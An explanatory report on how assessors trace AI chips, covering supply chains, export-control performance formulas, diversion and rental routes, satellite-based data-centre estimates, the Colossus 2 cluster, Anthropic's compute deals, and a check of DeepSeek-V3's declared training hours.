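# Tracing AI Chips: How Assessors Establish Who Supplied a Developer's Computing Hardware, Where It Runs and What It Trained

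## AI chips, their suppliers and the ways to obtain computing power

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei sells the Ascend line in China. To train a large model, a developer connects thousands of these chips into a cluster with a fast network and runs them for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a large cluster needs a lot of electricity, so the hardware leaves traces in trade, property and power records.

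Governments have two reasons to follow those traces. The United States restricts the supply of the most powerful chips, especially to companies in China. Some laws also depend on how much computing a developer used. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls assume that someone can confirm the end user after a sale, detect shipments through third countries and keep restricted parties from renting chips, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no means of doing any of this.

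An assessor, who may be an official, a researcher or a journalist, therefore has to establish who supplied the hardware, where it is, who uses it and whether it did the training that the developer claims. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, a customs form can show that a server is in Malaysia without showing who rents it.

### One chip from design to use

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, shows how many companies can handle a chip before a developer uses it. Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures it. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which describes the chips in the university's own cluster, lists TSMC's 4N process and 80 billion transistors. A packager then joins the silicon to its memory and tests the result. Nvidia offers the main version of the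 H100 in groups of four or eight inside other companies' servers, or in its own eight-chip DGX system. After the server stage, the supply chain continues through distributors and data centre operators to developers.

| Link | What it does | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (Nvidia) | Designs the chip, orders production, sells the product | Specifications, sales records, chip serial numbers |
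| Foundry (TSMC) | Makes the silicon | Production orders, batch numbers, physical features of the chip |
| Packager | Adds memory, assembles and tests | Assembly and test records |
| Server maker (Supermicro, Dell, sometimes Nvidia) | Builds chips into servers | Invoices, server serial numbers |
| Distributor or reseller | Buys and sells on | Invoices, customs entries, shipping papers, end-user declarations |
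| Data centre operator | Houses and powers the servers, may rent them out | Leases, power contracts, customer files, bills |
| Model developer | Trains the model | Training logs, technical reports |

The question of who supplied a developer's chips can therefore have several correct answers. Suppose that a developer rents H100s from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC fabricated the silicon, Dell built the servers, a reseller sold them, and the neocloud provides the computing power. A newspaper may write that Nvidia "supplied" the developer even if the two companies have never dealt with each other. In an export case, the relevant supplier is whoever shipped the goods across a border, while for a question about Chinese manufacturing it is the foundry.

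The records can also point to different countries, because invoices show where the buyer was billed, while customs entries show where the goods were shipped. Singapore is the usual example. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that chips Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore" (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*). A count of sales by billing address would still have placed them there. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged diversion to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

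Most of these records belong to private companies, which have little reason to publish them. US rules have begun to require some of the checking at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls unless they can show otherwise. According to a later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the ways to show this depend on whether the rules recognise the chip's designer or packager, so a foundry that wants to ship such a chip freely has to know who designed it.

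### Measuring computing power

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count separately, as they do in manufacturers' datasheets. Bit length is the size of the input numbers, such as 8 or 16 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data.

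For the standard H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and notes that the figure is half as large without sparsity. That leaves 1,979. Since Nvidia has already counted multiplication and addition separately, 1,979 is 2 × MacTOPS, and the rest is simple:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The result is the same at 16 bits, because the speed halves and the bit length doubles. An assessor who overlooked the note about sparsity would get 31,664. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a slower plug-in card, for which the same calculation gives 12,104. An invoice that lists only "H100" therefore leaves the computing power uncertain by about a quarter.

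Clusters often mix several kinds of chip, so analysts express their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. One way to convert is to divide a chip's TPP by 15,832. The figures below use approximate TPP values from the National Law Review (2026).

| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
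| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 164 |

The conversion is rough. It compares only peak arithmetic speeds, so the H200 scores the same as the H100 despite its larger and faster memory. A chip may also have a high TPP because of its speed at a very short bit length that a particular training run does not use. Analysts can base the ratio on another measure, such as speed at 16 bits, so two totals in H100-equivalents are comparable only if they use the same basis.

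### US export controls in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain items for supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The chip limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on TPP. The main threshold became 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score, with lower thresholds for chips that pack their performance into a small area. The same rule counts a subsidiary in a third country as Chinese if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters in China. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. The US government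 began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed course that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from such sales. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the stronger H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. As of early December 2026 the H200 policy still stands, but Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

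### Lawful purchase, diversion and rental

The three main ways for a developer to obtain computing power are buying chips lawfully, acquiring diverted chips and renting capacity. The National Law Review adds that Chinese companies can also design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it.

**Lawful purchase** leaves the fullest records. A company that wants to sell H200s to China must tell BIS how many it has shipped to American customers, and may send China and Macau no more than half that number. The buyer must screen its own customers. The seller must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a licensed H200 first enters the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff, and then goes to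 China. Each border crossing should produce a customs record.

It is hard to say how many H200s Chinese companies have received. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which show that BIS approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Measured by TPP, that is between 0.88 and 1.16 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of the two chips. These are approvals rather than deliveries, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing has meanwhile restricted imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

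Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper chips, not just the H200. Divided among 600,000 chips, it would come to $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either the Hong Kong figure is wrong, or most of the stored chips belong to other quarters' sales or do not yet count as sales.

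A licence also does not guarantee who ends up with the hardware. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s a month earlier despite being on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

**Diversion** means moving hardware to a place or user other than the one declared or authorised. Typically, a buyer in a third country orders servers, declares itself the end user and sends them on. The early paperwork may be genuine, and the false statement may come several sales after the chip left Nvidia. In 2025, federal investigators in Texas broke up a suspected ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with the name of a fake company. A customs officer who read only the new label would have had no reason to stop the goods. Smugglers don't report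 their shipments accurately, so any national total for diverted chips is an estimate.

With **rental**, or remote access, the chips stay at the location recorded in their paperwork, and the customer uses them over a network without taking possession. For several years this seemed to be a lawful way for Chinese companies to use chips that they could not buy. BIS restricted it in a rule posted in November 2026 and maintains that its older rules already covered part of it. The Korea Times cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. That figure measures capacity rather than chips, and much of the capacity could hold hardware that no rule restricts.

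When a developer rents chips, the operator holds the evidence. Ansari lists what cloud companies already record for billing and fraud detection: the types of chip allocated, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and each sees only its own part.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Public claims about chips vary in how much belief they deserve, and those from anonymous sources are the weakest. For example, Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. These sources may well know, but outsiders cannot question them or see their documents. Such a report still gives assessors a good reason to look for records.

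An official statement carries more weight because a named person answers for it and often has access to confidential files. But officials also have interests to protect. Wong was defending Singapore's reputation when he described Megaspeed's purchases, although his government is in a position to know what passed through its ports. Documents are better evidence than assertions. The House committee's licensing records are good evidence of what BIS approved, but they don't show whether anything was delivered.

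An indictment is more specific, because prosecutors must name the defendants and the offence. They usually also describe particular shipments, payments and messages, which others can compare with trade data. An indictment is still an accusation, and an American grand jury needs only probable cause to approve one and normally does not hear the defence. A conviction means that the defendant has admitted the charge or that a court has found it proved beyond reasonable doubt, but it establishes only what the offence requires. Prosecutors can win a conspiracy case without proving that any server reached China, and they do not need to establish which model anyone trained.

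An inspector who opens a server and matches the serial numbers inside it to sales records can establish that those chips were there that day. The owner could move them later, and the inspector learns little about who logs in from abroad. Who carries out the inspection also matters. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia carries out checks at customers' sites, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result.

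Measuring the chip itself gives the strongest evidence of what the hardware is. A laboratory can test its speed, or take it apart and identify the process used to make it, without relying on the label or invoice. This is why the January 2026 rule has the laboratory choose the sample and forbids it from having any financial interest in the sale. The results do not show where the chip goes afterwards.

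It is harder to prove that a cluster trained a particular model, because a chip of known type in a known building could have been used for something else. Operators' logs help if the operator is honest. Power records help less because on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as Ansari notes. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study in which researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models and interpreted them as signs of training on Blackwell chips. If they are right, the patterns identify the type of chip but not its location or owner. A developer that rented Blackwell chips abroad could leave the same patterns as one that used smuggled chips at home.

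## Colossus 2: suppliers and size of a cluster that is not hidden

Colossus 2 is a group of AI data centre buildings in Memphis, Tennessee, and neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's company xAI bought the first site in 2025 to train Grok, its line of language models. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026, so the business now appears in sources as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Nobody is trying to hide the cluster, so it should be among the easiest large clusters for outsiders to trace. Musk posts chip counts on X, SpaceX has described the hardware to investors, and the power plant needs public permits.

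### Owner, suppliers and site

The most useful document is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, before the company sold shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a post on X. SpaceX reports that the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200 processors and the next has 110,000 GB300s, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The company expected a further expansion to add at least 220,000 GB300s.

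That settles who designed the chips, but it is less clear who sold them, because SpaceX's purchase orders are private. According to TechRadar's *Our ability to achieve orbital AI at scale*, the company buys all its GPUs through such orders and has no long-term contracts with direct chip suppliers.

The makers of the servers and the network are even harder to identify. SpaceX describes the capacity it rents to one customer as Nvidia GPUs with "high-speed networking and interconnects", but names no manufacturer for either. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, mentions 800-gigabit network cards in one of the newer buildings, but not their maker. An assessor who needed the names would have to see SpaceX's invoices or read the labels in the racks. The missing names matter little here, because an American company may lawfully buy these servers from anyone who sells them.

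Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in the research group's data centre directory, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips. But ServerNews' *Крупнейшая инвестиция в истории Миссисипи* reported in January that xAI also leases equipment from a business founded by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which raised $5.4 billion to buy Nvidia chips and other hardware for xAI to use. SpaceX also lists debts from "failed sale-leaseback transactions" involving AI infrastructure. In such a deal, a company sells equipment and rents it back, but accounting rules treat the money as a loan, so the equipment stays on the company's balance sheet even if someone else holds legal title. Neither ServerNews nor SpaceX identifies the buildings that house the leased chips.

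The original building is a former warehouse at 5400 Tulane Road in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*. Such listings go out of date quickly, and this one still describes the site as under construction, with room for up to 350,000 GPUs. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) gives planned chip counts for the later buildings. Macrohard is to hold 330,000 chips, and Macrohardrr and Minihard 220,000 each. Two further sites in Southaven, a former police and fire training ground and a former store for Spam tinned meat, are to take about 420,000 between them. The total is about 1.2 million, but counting only the buildings in Memphis gives a much smaller number.

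Power comes from several suppliers. According to Cleanview, utilities told the company that it would wait years for a connection, so it brought in mobile gas generators. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that Mississippi regulators approved 41 gas turbines at Southaven, totaling 1.2 gigawatts, and upheld that permit in November. Civil rights and environmental groups allege that the company ran other turbines without permits, and a federal lawsuit continues. Tesla is supplying 3.3 gigawatt-hours of battery storage, according to *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026). At the end of November, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility for the region, connected the site to its grid. Musk put the new supply at almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure.

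Assessors also need the names of a developer's subsidiaries when they search regulators' records. In October, Mississippi's environmental department wrote to MZX Tech LLC, a SpaceXAI subsidiary, to complain that construction had begun before a storm-water permit covered it. A search for "xAI" or "SpaceX" could have missed the notice.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. They buy high-resolution commercial images and use free ones from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are blurrier but frequent enough to show when a builder clears the land and puts on the roof. To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical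 substation.

Permits add details that overhead images don't show. Operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application may include the capacity of each generator, the building plans, the address and the owner. Backup capacity is often close to the site's peak load, but at the largest AI sites it can be far lower.

The researchers then estimate power from the cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a capacity per unit. The next step is:

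IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. The cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the formula divides by an overhead factor to exclude that heat. The researchers then multiply IT power by another factor to get the facility's total power. By default, this factor is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

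At a Google site in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for seven towers with two large fans each, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and the Fairwater mistake arose at that step.

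The real cooling capacity could in principle be half or double the model's figure, but where the researchers had another value for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

When they know the number and type of chips, they work in the other direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

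The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can rarely use it, because few owners publish their chip counts.

An image of Colossus 2 from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. That is close to the roughly 210 megawatts of computing power that SpaceX disclosed for the first cluster in June 2026. Epoch AI dates this cluster from October 19, 2025, when the batteries looked complete and the gas turbines appeared to be connected, although images can't show whether the servers were switched on. Trade publications date the opening to January 2026, three months later.

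Assessors can also use satellite images to check an owner's claims. Musk said the new site had a gigawatt of capacity, but analysts who studied images of it found enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to ServerNews.

### Converting megawatts into chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts, which made it the largest operating AI data centre in September. In October, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses overtook it with 1,037 megawatts.

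The 946 megawatts depend mostly on SpaceX's own figures. The company reported 210 megawatts for the first cluster, 220 for the second and over 400 for the next expansion. Then:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946

Satellite images provide a check on this sum. Epoch AI used them to calculate that the cooling on site in June could support about 850 megawatts and the generators about 900. Both figures are a little below 946 megawatts but well within the method's margin of error. This method could rule out a claim of two gigawatts, but it can't distinguish 850 megawatts from 946.

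By SpaceX's counts, the three clusters have about 440,000 chips, or 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip. An assessor without those counts would have to assume a chip model to convert power into a number of chips. SpaceX's filing gives enough information to work out the power per chip for three chip models, because the company also reports that 100,000 H100s at its older Colossus site draw about 130 megawatts. The table applies the factor of 1.14 and shows how many chips 946 megawatts could support, and how many there would be if the owner had installed only some of that number.

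| If every chip were a | Server power per chip | Fully installed | 75% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.30 kW | 638,000 | 479,000 | 319,000 |
| GB200 | 1.91 kW | 435,000 | 326,000 | 217,000 |
| GB300 | 2.00 kW | 415,000 | 311,000 | 207,000 |

The same power figure could therefore correspond to about 200,000 to 640,000 chips. Whether the chips are GB200s or GB300s hardly changes the count. Mistaking Blackwell chips for H100s would raise the estimated count by about half but lower the estimated computing capacity, because each H100 is much slower.

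Counts of GB200s are ambiguous because the name strictly refers to a module with two GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single GPUs. If SpaceX had meant modules, each GPU in the first cluster would draw less than a kilowatt, which is less than the company reports for the older and slower H100. SpaceX therefore almost certainly meant single GPUs.

The total in H100-equivalents also depends on how the chips are compared. Epoch AI compares them by their speed at 8 bits and gets 1.11 million for the 440,000 chips. The ratios based on TPP, the US export-control measure, give about 1.38 million for the same hardware.

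The share installed is the hardest part to check. SpaceX publishes a total for all its data centres, called nameplate compute draw, which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one draws. The total was 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Commits $74B To New AI Campuses* (2026). SpaceX says this measure does not represent actual consumption. The March total also exceeds the sum of the clusters the company had described by then. Those at Colossus 2 came to 430 megawatts, and Heffernan gives just over 300 for the older site, which leaves roughly 250 unexplained. Chips that were in the racks but not yet running could account for the difference, as could a broader definition of what each chip draws. Skidmore also finds it unclear how much of the company's claimed capacity is running and how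 much still lacks electricity.

Recent figures for Colossus 2 differ. According to Heffernan, Musk wrote on September 25 that the site had 550,000 Blackwell chips and would add 440,000 more by the end of November. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which puts Colossus 2 back in first place. At Epoch's usual ratio, that is about 584,000 chips, slightly more than Musk's count for September and far below the 990,000 he predicted for November. Either the expansion is late or the estimate does not yet include it. Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) reports that Musk wrote on December 6 that the site would have about twice 1,246 megawatts in around 30 days. Such a site could run roughly the 1.2 million chips he has promised, so his forecasts of power and chip count are consistent, but both come from Musk himself.

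### What securities filings show about users

SpaceX's filing identifies at least some of the users of Colossus 2, which no satellite image would have revealed. The company was training its Grok-5 model there in June. It had agreed in April to provide computing capacity to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and in May to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month. Those GPUs are spread across Colossus and Colossus 2, but SpaceX does not say how many are at each site. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus, the older site, as Heffernan writes, about 100,000 of the GPUs would be at Colossus 2.

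Later disclosures added Google as a customer, which is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Saleem's *SpaceX locks Google into a $920 million per month compute deal*. ServerNews also lists the developer Reflection. But companies do not have to name every customer, and SpaceX identified one buyer only by a label in its first quarterly report after going public, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

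Filings are especially useful when a developer relies on several suppliers, because no single site will show all its hardware. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its filing names its main suppliers of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes the agreements.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
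| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
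| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD Instinct MI450 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

An assessor can learn from this table that Anthropic depends on four families of chips, and that it gets Google's TPUs from Broadcom as well as from Google. Adding up the last two columns would not give the size of Anthropic's hardware, because some amounts are minimums, others are ceilings, and much of the equipment does not exist yet. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period, but it must pay Google and Amazon the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The public filing also leaves the overall total blank (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals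 AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

The figures also change quickly. A confidential draft that reporters saw in September put the SpaceXAI deal at up to $84.5 billion and the Microsoft deal at $31.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Both figures were more than 40% higher in the public version a month later.

A customer's total payment also does not show how many chips it rents, because the price per GPU varies. Under the May agreement, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,850 a month per GPU, while Google pays about $8,360. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it has the full capacity. That would rent roughly 800,000 GPUs at Anthropic's May price, or 370,000 at Google's. The price difference may reflect newer chips, different services or a tighter market, and outsiders cannot separate these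 effects using the filings.

Suppliers' filings can help check a developer's account, as they do with SpaceX and Anthropic. However, capefearadvisors observes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the largest arrangements never appear as a separate line in the sellers' reports. A company as large as Google or Amazon reports one customer's chips only as part of its total for cloud services.

None of these documents connects a chip to a model, so an assessor cannot tell from them which chips trained a given version of Claude. When it expanded its partnership with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. In its filing, it describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware gives a combined estimate for training, research and internal use of at least $5.9 billion, out of the $8.9 billion Anthropic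 spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

### Where images and permits fall short

Satellite images can show where a data centre is, roughly how much power its equipment can support and when construction took place. Permits can add the owner's name and the planned generating capacity. Neither normally identifies the chip model, the seller or the remote user.

A correction to the entry for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, shows that assessors can learn little about a site's chips from its power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that on November 6 the researchers lowered the site's estimated power by only 1%, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but replaced an assumed 100,700 Ascend 910C chips with a mixture of three Ascend models and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. This raised the estimated number of chips by more than 70% and lowered the estimated computing capacity by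 45%, without requiring any change in what is visible from space.

Assessors can be equally unsure who owns or uses the chips. A week earlier, the researchers had changed the listed owner of the chips at a site in Inner Mongolia from the data centre company VNET to ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, marking the new entry as speculative. Unlike SpaceX, many operators and their customers keep their arrangements secret.

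These limits matter more in western China. In 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on planning documents, that companies there planned data centres for about 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow to be sold to China. Such documents identify the type of chip, which satellite images cannot do, but they show only what a company intends. A company might list Nvidia chips in an application because it has a supplier, because it hopes to find one or because an ambitious project is more likely to win approval.

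Images could test part of the claim. If all 115,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 170 megawatts of IT power, based on SpaceX's figures. Sites without that much cooling and electricity could not run them all. But the chips were meant for several data centres, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. It estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

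Even if an assessor found 170 megawatts of new capacity, the hardware could be Huawei's. The Wuhu site has more power than that, and by the current estimate most of its chips are Huawei designs or Nvidia models made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry on another site in Inner Mongolia, relies partly on which chips were available to infer what the buildings contain. That inference would fail if the chips were smuggled, because official supply figures leave smuggled chips out. The same problem would apply to the site that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly has in the region.

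At Colossus 2 the owner's filing fills this gap. A company with restricted chips has good reason not to publish one, since it could expose its suppliers to prosecution. To confirm that the chips in Bloomberg's documents arrived, an assessor would need delivery records, serial numbers from the racks or a witness who had seen the chips.

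## DeepSeek: declared hardware and disputed hardware

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. When it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it disclosed which chips it had used and for how long. It made no such disclosure in its report on V4, which came out in April 2026. Two months before that release, a US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Assessors can therefore check DeepSeek's own declaration for V3, but they have only allegations and indirect clues for V4.

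### Checking the declaration for V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s (H100s with slower links between chips). The company reports the training time in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
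| Total | 2,788,000 |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and reason. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million.

To check the pre-training figure, an assessor can estimate how many arithmetic operations the run needed. A common rule of thumb is six per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the numbers in the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

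V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

2,664,000 hours × 3,600 = 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 = about 340 trillion operations per second per chip

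The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 at 16 bits, about 989 trillion operations per second. The declared run therefore reached about 35% of that peak, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. A result of 95% would have suggested that DeepSeek had left out some of the hours.

The comparison with the 16-bit peak is partly a convention, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit number format for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Even at that peak, the pre-training would have taken at least 460,000 H800 chip-hours. DeepSeek declared almost six times as many, which is well within what the hardware can do. But the check is loose, since a declaration of half as many hours would also have passed.

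DeepSeek published a second set of figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper about hardware. DeepSeek measured 272.8 billion tokens a day when training V3 on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, which matches the result of dividing 2,664,000 chip-hours among 2,048 chips. The paper gives a higher speed per chip than the rule of thumb does, 385 trillion operations per second, because it also counts the arithmetic of attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another). The two documents agree, but both come from DeepSeek, so neither independently confirms the other.

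The design of V3 also fits the declared hardware. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The links between servers were about four times slower still, and DeepSeek designed the model around this gap. Each token can go to experts on at most four servers, which reduces the traffic between them. A developer has to choose such a limit before training, so DeepSeek could not have added it to the report afterwards. However, the limit would have been just as useful on H100s, whose links within a server are faster.

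### What the check cannot exclude

The calculation uses chip-hours, so it cannot establish the size of the cluster. With 4,096 chips, DeepSeek would have used the same number of chip-hours in half the time. Replacing every H800 with an H100 would not have changed the result either. The calculation does rule out some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100. That chip has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second and no FP8 arithmetic, so A100s could not have done the declared work in the declared chip-hours.

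Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and hours. If the company had actually used 20 trillion tokens in the same number of hours, its chips would have averaged about 460 trillion operations per second each, or 47% of their 16-bit peak, which is high but not impossible for a run that mostly used 8-bit arithmetic.

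DeepSeek also states that its total excludes earlier research and experiments. The excluded experiments can be large. Before it committed to FP8, for example, the company tested the format on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, training them on about a trillion tokens. To work out how much computing it took to develop V3, rather than to train the final version once, an assessor would need the records of all such experiments.

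### One training run and the company's whole stock

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published a much larger estimate of DeepSeek's hardware in early 2025. It believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more of the weaker H20s. TechSpot's report on the analysis gives the total as around 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, so the total does not mean 50,000 H100s.

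DeepSeek reported the chips it used for one run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips the company had access to. The estimate is therefore not proof that DeepSeek lied about V3, although some readers took it that way. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the chips and use them for trading, research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The declared total for V3 is 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that 50,000 chips would provide if they ran for a year.

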